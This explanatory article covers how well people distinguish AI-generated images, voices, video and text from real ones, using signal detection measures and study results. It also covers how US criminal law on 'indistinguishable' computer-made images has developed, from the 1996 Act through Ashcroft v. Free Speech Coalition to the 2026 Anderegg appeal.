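# Standards that depend on whether people can tell machine output from the real thing

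## What these standards are and how telling apart is measured

An indistinguishability standard is a rule, test or check whose outcome depends on whether people can tell machine output from real or human-made material. Alan Turing proposed one in 1950, before today's generators, the AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video. Legislatures, courts, researchers and the offices that issue identity documents rely on others, often without stating that the outcome depends on whether people can tell the difference.

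The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. An intimate image made or altered with software is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that person.

The best-known test is Turing's, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing an introverted young person, over the real human 73% of the time.

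Ratings can also test whether people can tell machine output from the real thing. Researchers studying whether generated pictures of food can replace photographs in eating studies ask people to score each picture's "realism". *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* (2026) defines this as how far viewers judge the picture to show a genuine photograph or real food. An official who accepts a portrait for an identity document is making the same sort of check. The portrait may blend several people's faces so that all of them can use the document. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) mention this trick alongside wholly synthetic faces in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*.

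### What each standard needs from people

The forgery statute covers only images that would fool a viewer. A clumsy composite falls outside the definition, even if it humiliates the person it shows. As generators improve, more of their images will meet the definition. The U.S. Code has a similar clause on sexual imagery of children, where "indistinguishable" means that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the picture shows an actual minor. That definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

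The main measure in the Turing test is the pass rate, the share of trials in which judges mistake the machine for the human. The machine succeeds when the judge is wrong, so a high pass rate is a valid result and doesn't mean the test has broken down.

A party authenticates evidence in court by showing that it is what the party says it is. Under the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, judges screen contested exhibits, juries decide whether the exhibits they see are genuine, and lawyers probe authenticity in cross-examination. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that this process depends on an unstated assumption that the people involved can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for it to work (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026)).

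Identity checks and, a little less obviously, many ratings share that premise. A realism score separates photographs from generated pictures only while raters notice a difference between them. Once they stop noticing, the score may still measure something, such as lighting or how appetising the dish looks, but it no longer indicates where the picture came from.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Measuring whether people can tell machine output from the real thing takes at least two numbers, because a judge's answers depend both on how well they see a difference and on how readily they say "machine-made". Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception, such as listening for a tone, and later applied to lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe the model in *Calculation of signal detection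 theory measures*. Each item gives the judge some level of an inner impression, which here would be suspicion. The judge answers "machine-made" whenever the suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Real items also arouse some suspicion, so their range overlaps with that of machine-made items, and the judge mistakes some of each for the other.

The hit rate is the share of machine-made items that the judge calls machine-made. The false alarm rate is the share of real items that the judge wrongly calls machine-made. Lowering the level of suspicion at which the judge calls an item machine-made raises both rates. A judge can catch more fakes while mislabeling fewer real items only if the judge's levels of suspicion for the two kinds of item overlap less, which means the judge is better at telling them apart.

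Accuracy on machine-made items alone is misleading. A judge who calls everything fake scores 100% on the fakes, even if they can't tell them from real items. Their false alarm rate is also 100%, and they get half right on an even mix of real and fake items.

Some judges lean heavily towards one answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 AI models that read images as well as text to sort 198 portraits into real and AI-made. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI portraits but got only 31.8% of the real photographs right. Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite, getting 98.5% of the real photographs right but catching only 9.1% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits.

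Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. The middle corresponds to 50%, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. Similarly, z(5%) is −1.64. In the model, d′ is the distance between the judge's average suspicion of fakes and average suspicion of real items. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell them apart.

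Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate would be simpler, but the result would change with the judge's threshold. A hypothetical judge with a hit rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 29% has a gap of 42 points. If that judge became more suspicious of everything without getting better at telling the two apart, the theory predicts that a hit rate of 90% would come with a false alarm rate of about 57%. The gap would shrink to 33 points, while d′ would stay at 1.11.

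Response bias is the general lean towards one answer. The usual measure, c, is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. If answering "machine-made" counts as a detection, a negative c means a lean towards "machine-made" and a positive c means a lean towards "real". Bias can change a lot while sensitivity stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which the wording of the reasonable-doubt instruction changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

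The same worry applies to any course that trains people to spot fakes. The intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) saw 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones during their training, which might only have taught them to say "AI" more often. A rise in accuracy could not rule this out, so the researchers computed d′ and c from the answers before and after training.

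A judge with a high d′ can still give poor verdicts, though. In the portrait study, Claude Fable 5 had a higher d′ than GPT-5.6 Sol (3.41 against 3.13) but a lower accuracy when real and AI portraits counted equally (88.6% against 92.8%). It caught every fake but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. Sensitivity describes what a judge could achieve with a well-placed threshold, while the verdicts also depend on the threshold the judge actually uses. A jury with high sensitivity could still reject a defendant's genuine alibi video if it called videos fake too readily.

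The formula separates sensitivity from bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for real and fake items, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption particularly doubtful. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because their z values are infinite. If both rates are 100%, as with the judge who calls everything fake, most researchers set d′ to zero. If only one is extreme, a common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of fake items and to the number of real items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's guesses about which of their online teammates were AI.

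### Choosing between two items

Another way to deal with bias is to use a forced choice between two items. The judge sees one real item and one machine-made item together and has to say which is which. A general tendency to answer "real" cannot affect the score, because exactly one of the two is real. The only bias that can remain is a habit of picking the left or the right side, and experimenters can randomise the sides.

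Turing's original set-up, in which one judge talks to both a person and a machine, has this form. Jones and Bergen give this form as a reason for preferring the three-party test to the simpler version, in which the judge talks to only one partner and may call everyone human. With two partners, the judge knows that one is a machine and can compare them directly.

If the assumptions about suspicion hold, d′ can be converted into a judge's expected accuracy on pairs, which is Φ(d′/√2). Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 1.11 corresponds to about 78% correct on pairs, and a d′ of 0.20 to about 56%. *Represented but misread* (2026), in which language models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, converts in the other direction. It calculates d′ from a figure equivalent to the share of pairs in which the AI text gets the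 higher suspicion score, so it doesn't need to fix a threshold.

Presenting genuine and machine-made items in pairs allows clean measurement, but people rarely encounter such pairs outside the laboratory. A juror, for example, hears one recording without a genuine version to compare it with.

### What a verdict is worth when fakes are rare

Each rate is measured on only one kind of item, so neither depends on the share of fakes in the pile, but the chance that a "machine-made" verdict is correct does. Suppose 100 items in a pile of 1,000 are machine-made, and the judge with rates of 71% and 29% sorts them. The judge flags 71 of the 100 fakes and 261 of the 900 real items, so 71 of the 332 flagged items, or 21%, are machine-made. That is higher than the 10% chance each item had before the verdict, but a flagged item is still probably real.

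A weaker judge, who flags 54% of fakes and 46% of real items, flags 54 fakes and 414 real items, so the probability that a flagged item is fake rises only from 10% to 11.5%. The table shows results for both hypothetical judges with other mixes of fake and real items.

| | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 71% | 54% |
| False alarm rate | 29% | 46% |
| d′ | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| Expected accuracy on pairs | 78% | 56% |
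| Chance that a flagged item is machine-made, if half of all items are | 71% | 54% |
| The same, if one item in ten is | 21% | 11.5% |
| The same, if one in a hundred is | 2.4% | 1.2% |

A verdict of "machine-made" multiplies the odds that an item is machine-made by the judge's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate. That factor is about 2.4 for the stronger judge and about 1.2 for the weaker one. If the odds start at one to nine, both factors leave them well below even. A verdict of "real" from the weaker judge is also weak evidence, since it lowers the chance that the item is machine-made only from 10% to 8.6%.

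Many experiments use an even mix of real and machine-made items, which makes a judge's accusations look more reliable than they would be where fakes are rare. Where most items are fake, even a mediocre judge's accusations will mostly be right, but the judge will still wrongly label some genuine items as fake.

### Chance, worse than chance, and beyond any method

"People can't tell the difference" can describe three different states of affairs, and they have different consequences for a standard.

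People may perform at chance, which means that their d′ is zero, they get half of all pairs right, and their verdicts carry no information. Chance performance is hard to establish because bored judges produce it too. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges took it for the human in only 23% of games, so they were evidently trying. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 looked close to chance with an overall pass rate of 56%, but its rate was 45% among undergraduates and 65% among people recruited online.

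People can also score below chance, which means that they find the fakes more real than the real items. Gray and colleagues showed untrained people faces from StyleGAN3, a face generator, one at a time, and two separate groups had an average d′ of −0.47 and −0.49. Those groups leaned towards answering "real", so the researchers also tested new groups with pairs of faces, where that lean cannot affect the score. These groups correctly picked the synthetic face 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test is also a below-chance result, since its judges identified the real human in only 27% of games.

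Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative d′ values to sampling error or to people mixing up the answer buttons. With good fakes, d′ can also be negative because the judge takes a real cue as evidence for the wrong answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) documented this in GPT-4, which was asked to pick the human's answer from pairs in which GPT-4 had written the other one. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer, and the judge took length as a sign of a human author. Its d′ was −1.11, so reversing its verdicts would have produced a decent detector.

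It is still unclear how common the effect is. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear "hyperreal." These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports it again and finds it stronger in older adults. But *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found the opposite, with people calling real faces real more often than fake ones. That study used faces from a diffusion model, a different type of generator, and a more racially varied set of faces. It seems safer to attribute below-chance results to particular generators and sets of faces than to treat them as a general law about fakes.

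Finally, it may be that no method could tell the items apart. This is a much stronger claim, and human failure does not establish it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a failure of encoding, where the machine's output overlaps so closely with human output that the information needed to tell them apart is effectively absent, from a failure of readout, where the information is there but the judge misses it. They tested the difference on short written answers to questions about stories. When the AI answers came from GPT-5, people scored a d′ of 0.77 at finding the AI's answer and 0.27 at finding the human's. GPT-5 as the judge scored about 2.0 on both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two sources with 92.5% accuracy. People's difficulty with these answers was therefore mostly a failure of readout.

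The strong claim, that no method can tell the two apart, is hard to support because a failed detector shows only that this detector failed. Many legal standards don't require such evidence. The TAKE IT DOWN Act refers to a reasonable person, so an image that forensic software flags at once can still be "indistinguishable" under the statute. If people do worse than chance at telling generated faces from real ones, the faces are statistically distinguishable, but this doesn't matter under the U.S. Code's definition of "indistinguishable", which depends on what an ordinary viewer would conclude. When a court has to decide whether a recording is genuine, however, it matters why jurors can't tell. If the recording contains signs that they miss (a readout problem), an expert or software may be able to point them out. If it contains no such signs (an encoding problem), the proof has to come from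 somewhere else.

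## How well people now tell machine output from the real thing

US adults recognise about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-made, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Das reports these figures in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The drop suggests that newer images look more like photographs. But both figures cover only AI images, and how close people are to guessing also depends on how often they mistake real images for AI-made ones. If they mistook 20% of real images, for example, recognising 54% of AI images would give a d′ of about 0.94, on a scale where 0 means guessing.

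### Images judged alongside photographs

Two studies from 2025 also tested people on photographs, and both found accuracy close to guessing. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran an online game with 120 pictures of men and women. The real ones came from a large collection of captioned web images, and Pavão gave their captions to Midjourney v7 so that the generated pictures would have similar poses, clothes and settings. Over 233 rounds of 20 pictures, 165 players got 54% right (52% on the AI images and 56% on the photographs). Many of them had found the game through Pavão's social and professional networks, so they probably knew more about AI than most people.

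People scored even lower in *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, a September 2025 study by the market research firm Conjointly. In it, 301 US adults judged six photographs and six images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They correctly identified 52% of the AI images and 49% of the photographs. Conjointly reports that only 9% of them got at least 70% of the images right, which means nine or more of the 12. About 7% of people would do that by tossing a coin.

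People did better in other studies. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from over 12,500 players of Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz and found a success rate of 62% (*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*). Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues collected 539,749 answers from 37,568 visitors to a public website between February and June 2024. The visitors were right about 76% of the time on AI images and 74% on photographs (*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, 2025).

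*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the highest score. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits, some real and some from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. They judged 85.2% correctly on average. That is far above the roughly 67% a participant would have scored by answering "AI" every time, since two thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made.

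The table puts these results side by side. Each d′ follows from the study's average rates, so it is only approximate.

| Study | Images | AI images called AI | Photographs called real | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das | Early Midjourney models | 71% | – | – | – |
| Das | Models released since 2025 | 54% | – | – | – |
| Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues | Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, 2024 | 76% | 74% | 75% | 1.35 |
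| Roca and colleagues | Microsoft quiz | – | – | 62% | – |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | – | – | 85% | – |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7, hand-picked | 52% | 56% | 54% | 0.19 |
| Conjointly | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 49% | about 50% | 0.03 |

### Why the scores range from 50% to 85%

Detection rates vary between studies partly because the generators differ in age. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real Photos* (2025) reports that the Microsoft researchers thought their 62% success rate was probably too high for current images, because newer generators had since appeared. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, reports that Högemann and colleagues (2025) tested people on images of landscapes, architecture and interiors, and that detection fell substantially for the more advanced models.

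But the age of the generators can't explain why Pavão's players scored 54% and Kim and Kim's participants 85%, since both studies used generators current in 2025. People also didn't always do well on older images. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites two 2024 studies, by Cooke and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, with average accuracies of 49% and 61%.

One likely reason for the gap is that generators leave different traces. Kim and Kim's participants most often said they had relied on a painting-like look, texture or intuition. Among phone users, those who named texture scored four points higher than the rest, after adjusting for age, sex and other strategies. ChatGPT-4o's portraits were also harder to classify than Imagen 3's, so results for one generator may not apply to another, even one from the same year.

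Another reason is that the studies used selected images. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues generated over 3,000 images and kept 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance. They then excluded from their averages every image that more than 90% of viewers classified correctly, which removed 68 AI images but only four photographs. Their 76% therefore understates how often people would have recognised the generators' ordinary output.

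They also measured how much their selection of images had affected recognition. They reran the prompts for 39 of the chosen images at least 11 times each and showed people all the results. The chosen images were harder to recognise as machine-made than 84% of the new ones. The difference was greatest for the most deceptive images. Where only 30% to 50% of viewers had recognised the chosen image, the recognition rate for the new versions was 31 percentage points higher.

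Whether a hand-picked sample is the right one depends on the standard. Someone who forges a photograph for a lawsuit needs only one good image and can throw away fifty bad ones, so Pavão's figure is more relevant for courts. The average output matters more for social networks, because someone who wants to flood one with thousands of fakes can't inspect each of them.

Subject matter also makes a difference. In the Microsoft quiz, PetaPixel reports, people got 65% right on faces and 59% on landscapes, so faces seem to be easier to judge than scenery. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, whose images all showed people, found that close-up portraits were harder to recognise as AI than full-body pictures (72.7% against 77.2%). A face against a blurred background has fewer details, such as hands, shadows or guitar strings, for a generator to get wrong.

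Knowing a person's face may not help people spot a fake either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* tested pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT and DALL·E, OpenAI's image model. Viewers could not tell them from photographs, even though the experimenters barred mobile phones and showed the pictures large enough to inspect properly.

People tell AI images from photographs more accurately when they look for longer, at least when the AI images contain visible mistakes. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues assigned viewing times at random. Visitors recognised 72% of the AI images after one second and 82% after 20 seconds. The share of AI images that most viewers took for photographs fell from 43% to 17%. On real photographs, accuracy levelled off at 77% after five seconds, perhaps because a real photograph seldom contains anything that proves it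 is real. In Pavão's study, slower answers were also more accurate, but the players chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

All these participants knew that some of the pictures were fake. Visitors to the website in 2024 at first called 63% of the images AI-generated, but this bias toward answering "AI" faded after a few pictures. People scrolling through a news feed get no such warning and often look at a picture for less than a second, so they probably catch fewer fakes than these experiments suggest.

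The averages also hide large differences between images. In the 2024 experiment, between 32% and 99% of viewers recognised a given AI image, and between 28% and 92% recognised a given photograph as real. Pavão's pictures ranged from 26% to 87%. This matters when a law depends on whether a particular image is indistinguishable from a real one, because an overall accuracy of 75% or 54% doesn't show how many people that image would fool.

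### Voices and video

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones, which are synthetic voices built to sound like a particular person, for the real speaker 80% of the time. The report treats this as evidence of a growing risk of impersonation. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often listeners reject genuine recordings, which they may sometimes do because background noise or a cold can make a real voice sound wrong.

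Synthetic voices have improved quickly. In 2020, listeners still rated synthetic speech below human speech for quality and clarity, according to a review of earlier work by Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues. They write that by the time of their own paper, listeners could no longer tell 20-second recordings of AI voices from authentic ones. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found that skill at detecting AI-generated faces doesn't simply carry over to voices, or vice versa.

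The evidence on video is older and more mixed. Köbis and colleagues (2021) found that people could not reliably detect deepfake videos, and that neither raising their awareness nor paying them for correct answers helped, as Kim and Kim recount. In experiments by Groh and colleagues (2022), people did much better than chance, though they tended to answer "real" and judged real videos more accurately than deepfakes. One possible explanation for the better result is that people are sensitive to how faces move, so a video gives them more cues than a still.

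Sound may add further clues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI output combining video, audio and text appears easier to detect than text or audio alone. The generator has to get each extra channel right and also make the channels match. But the experiments of 2021 and 2022 came before today's video generators, so they are weak evidence that people could detect a current AI video.

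### Text and the people who use chatbots a lot

Most readers do badly on text as well. Frank and colleagues (2024) tested people in several countries on images, audio and text, and found that they often could not tell state-of-the-art machine-made samples from human-made ones. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) asked people to judge excerpts from German theses, and Pavão counts their result among those only slightly above random guessing. After five minutes of live chat, in which they could ask questions, people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

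Readers have trouble partly because they look for the wrong things. They tend to treat grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, as Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues note in their review. Modern chatbots rarely make such mistakes and people often do, though the rule may have made sense for the clumsy text generators of ten years ago.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who frequently use chatbots are an exception and detect AI text very well. This fits with Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-5's short answers differ from human ones in ways that most people miss. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day has a good chance of learning such differences.

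For text, the claim that "people can't tell" describes only readers without much practice. It is unclear whether practised readers will keep their advantage, since the result dates from 2025 and chatbots' habits of style change from one model to the next. But heavy users keep meeting the new habits, unlike people who learned a fixed list of warning signs.

### Training and experience with images

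For images, familiarity with AI helps less. Neither of the two 2024 studies cited in *Human vs. AI* found a significant effect of experience with AI-generated content. Kim and Kim did find that phone users who came across AI content more often scored higher, but the rank correlation was modest (0.25, where 1 is a perfect match).

Lessons can help more. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts on 40 images before a half-hour lesson and 40 others after it. Two groups saw the sets in opposite orders, so that a difference in the sets' difficulty would not be mistaken for learning. The lesson covered errors such as malformed hands, waxy skin, unreadable lettering and shadows that point in different directions.

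The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points). Their d′ rose by 0.36 and their response bias did not change significantly, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Most of the gain was on photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points. The 4-point gain on AI images was too small to rule out chance.

Earlier courses on faces had tended to do the reverse, making people better at identifying generated faces but worse at identifying real ones. In Chen and colleagues (2025), accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on generated faces and fell by 5 on real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues report the same trade-off in two other experiments, the one by Gray and colleagues and one with 184 participants by Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*. Lower accuracy on real faces is a drawback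 wherever genuine material has to be believed, as in court.

Such courses can make people more accurate as well as more suspicious. Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes pointing out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then gave people ten practice faces with feedback. Trained people scored above chance, while untrained people scored below it. The researchers also gave the course to "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Before training, super-recognisers caught 41% of the synthetic faces shown one at a time, compared with about 30% for everyone else. The course helped both groups by a similar amount, which suggests that super-recognisers had been using something other than the flaws it taught.

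Written advice seems to help less. Bray and colleagues (2023) gave some people labelled examples of synthetic faces and others a list of typical flaws, with or without reminders. The trained groups all scored around 60% and the untrained group scored 51%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

These gains are unlikely to hold for newer models. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, and the analysts judged images from the 2024 versions of Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The courses teach people to find particular mistakes, so trained viewers have little to look for once a generator stops making those mistakes. Even on the 2024 images, the analysts improved by about 40 points on portraits, but the estimates for full-body pictures and posed groups were slightly negative, though compatible with no change. They took the second test straight after the lesson, so the results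 don't show how much the analysts remembered later.

Professional experience is only limited reassurance. Before the lesson, analysts with no background in digital forensics got 63% right, and those with some got about 74%. Among those with some background, analysts with more than a year of it did no better than the rest. Each group had about ten people, so these comparisons are rough.

Some untrained people are very good at telling machine-made images from real ones. On the 2024 website, 34% of the people who judged at least ten images got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from random guessing. In Kim and Kim's study, accuracy on phones fell by 0.6 points per year of age, so a 60-year-old would score about 18 points below a 30-year-old. On computers the gap was about 7 points. Anyone applying a legal test built around a "reasonable person" has to decide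 how to handle this spread, because the same portrait may be obviously artificial to a student at a computer and convincing to a retired person on a phone.

### Confidence

Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, a November 2025 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that about 71% were at least somewhat confident that they would recognise an AI video. But the wording of the question makes a large difference. When YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026) asked 1,082 adult citizens how often they could tell, 35% answered "always" or "usually" for video, 31% for photographs and for voices, and 25% for text.

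People in Kim and Kim's study who rated their own ability higher also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. They rated themselves after judging the portraits but before seeing their scores, so some may have been reporting how easy the task had felt.

A group can be overconfident even if its more confident members do better than the rest. Conjointly has asked consumers about AI images three times since 2023 and found that their confidence stayed high while their performance declined. A confident witness who vouches for a photograph may therefore be a slightly better judge than a hesitant one and still be close to guessing. Pavão suggests that people don't correct their overconfidence because they remember the fakes they caught and mostly don't notice the ones that fooled them.

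## US criminal laws on images "indistinguishable" from real ones

Two US federal criminal laws depend on whether a viewer would mistake a computer-made picture for a photograph. One covers sexual imagery of children, and the other intimate images of identifiable people. Congress wrote the first in 1996 and rewrote it in 2003, after the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a picture loses constitutional protection by looking like an illegal one.

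### The 1996 ban on images that "appear to be" of a minor

The First Amendment protects most pictures, as it does most speech, but the Supreme Court allows some exceptions. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), governments may ban obscene material, which is roughly work that appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects private possession of obscene material at home.

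Sexual imagery of children falls under a stricter rule. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allows bans on distributing it whether or not it is obscene, because producing it involves abusing a child, circulating it adds to the harm, and selling it gives people a motive to make more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets governments punish people for possessing it, even at home.

*Ferber* and *Osborne* concerned pictures of real children, and so did the federal statute until 1996, when the Child Pornography Prevention Act added any picture that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Underwood, Schiffer and colleagues explained in the government's Supreme Court brief for *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that the change was partly meant to address a problem of proof. Under the older law, prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a picture showed a real child.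 A Senate report predicted that better computer imaging would make this "almost impossible", because anyone caught with a photograph could say that it might be a fake. The report called this a "built-in reasonable doubt argument".

The Act didn't specify to whom a picture had to "appear" to show a minor. Underwood and colleagues argued that the standard was how the picture would appear to a reasonable viewer with no cause for suspicion, and that Congress meant to ban only images virtually indistinguishable from photographs. On that reading, the Act didn't cover drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings. Four federal appeals courts upheld the ban, but the Ninth Circuit struck it down.

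### The Supreme Court's answer in 2002

The Supreme Court sided with the Ninth Circuit. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Kennedy read "appears to be" more literally than the government did. The words could cover a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene, or a Hollywood film in which an adult actor played a teenager, and the Act made no exception for artistic merit. Kennedy also held that *Ferber* didn't help the government, because that decision rested on the abuse involved in making the pictures, and no child is abused to make a picture of a child who doesn't exist.

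The government then argued that if even experts had difficulty telling computer images from photographs, the law had to ban both. Kennedy answered that this "turns the First Amendment upside down", because the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. He wrote, "Protected speech does not become unprotected merely because it resembles the latter." This reasoning doesn't depend on the Senate's forecast being wrong, and would apply even if nobody could ever tell a fake from a photograph.

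Kennedy was more sceptical of the government's claim that people exchange convincing fakes for real images and so help to sustain the market for real ones. The majority found this "somewhat implausible", since a producer who could sell a perfect substitute would have little reason to risk prosecution by abusing a child. This reasoning assumes that buyers either don't care whether a picture is real or can't find out.

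As a fallback, the government asked the Court to read the Act as shifting the burden of proof to defendants. The Act let some defendants avoid conviction by proving that everyone in the picture was an adult. Kennedy saw "serious constitutional difficulties" in making speakers prove that their speech is lawful, since someone who merely possesses a picture may be unable to prove who is in it or whether that person exists. The majority didn't decide whether a better defence could save such a law, because this one didn't cover people charged with possession or people who had made their images entirely by computer.

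Justice Thomas agreed with the result but left more room for a future law. He thought the proof argument was the government's best one, but rejected it because the government could not name any defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that the images were computer-generated. If technology ever made it impossible to enforce the laws on real images, Thomas wrote, the government should be free to regulate fakes narrowly, for example through a ban with an appropriate defence. Justice O'Connor would have upheld the ban on computer-made images of children, and Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia agreed with her on that point. Four of the nine justices thus thought that the government could ban such fakes or might one day be able to.

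### The 2003 definition and the separate obscenity offence

In the PROTECT Act of 2003, Congress replaced "appears to be" with "is indistinguishable from". The new wording is in section 2256 of the federal criminal code, *Definitions for chapter*. Paragraph (8)(A) covers images made using a real minor. Paragraph (8)(B) covers a digital or computer image that "is, or is indistinguishable from, that of a minor" engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Paragraph (8)(C) covers images created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in such conduct.

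Paragraph (11) defines "indistinguishable" as "virtually indistinguishable" to an ordinary person. It excludes drawings and similar artwork, a limit that the old statute did not state but that the government's lawyers had read into it. For (8)(B), Congress also adopted a narrower definition of sexual conduct and replaced "any visual depiction" with digital and computer images, so the wording does not cover the Renaissance painting in Kennedy's example.

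Congress also fixed the defence. A defendant charged under (8)(B), even only with possession, can now avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image.

When nobody can tell whether a picture is a photograph, the doubt helps the defendant under (8)(A), because the prosecution has to prove that the child is real. The same doubt helps the prosecution under (8)(B), because such a picture is "indistinguishable" from a photograph. The defendant then has to prove that it is a fake. Someone who generated the picture may have the prompts and files to do so, but someone who downloaded it probably doesn't, which is the difficulty that Kennedy raised in 2002.

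Paragraph (8)(C) applies only if the child is recognisable as an actual person, by face, likeness or a feature such as a birthmark, although prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is. Nobody challenged this paragraph in the 2002 case, and Kennedy remarked that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children".

The PROTECT Act also created an obscenity offence, section 1466A. It covers obscene visual depictions "of any kind" that show a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and it states that the minor need not exist. The picture doesn't have to look real either. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to review Eddie Seaton's conviction under this section for a hand-drawn cartoon that involved no real or real-looking person.

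Section 1466A can already cover cartoons, so better image generators do little to widen it. But prosecutors have to prove that the picture is obscene, and *Stanley* protects people who keep obscene material at home.

### United States v. Anderegg

Steven Anderegg's case tested whether that protection extends to AI-made images. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram account had sent a minor images that appeared to be AI-generated. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, a software engineer. Federal prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images made with the generator Stable Diffusion, and with transferring them to a child under 16. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "generated by AI is still CSAM".

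The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. On 25 August 2026, a three-judge panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, in an opinion by Judge Lee (2026).

The panel first had to decide whether *Stanley* applied. Prosecutors argued that it didn't, because Anderegg's computer and software had reached him through interstate commerce and because *Stanley* was about pictures of adults. Lee answered the first argument by quoting the trial judge's observation that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. On the second, Lee wrote that the decision in *Stanley* had depended on where the defendant kept the films, not on what they showed.

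The remaining question was whether AI-made images should be treated like real abuse imagery, which governments may ban even at home under *Osborne*. Prosecutors conceded that Anderegg's pictures showed no real child, but argued that offenders could use such pictures to groom children, that viewing them might make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that realistic fakes make real cases harder to prove. Lee held that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002 and that a lower court had to follow that ruling, despite the panel's "misgivings".

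Under the 2002 decision, the government could still justify a ban by showing a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and the abuse of children. Lee thought the prosecutors had merely restated the arguments from the earlier case. The panel itself reviewed some of the research and found it inconclusive.

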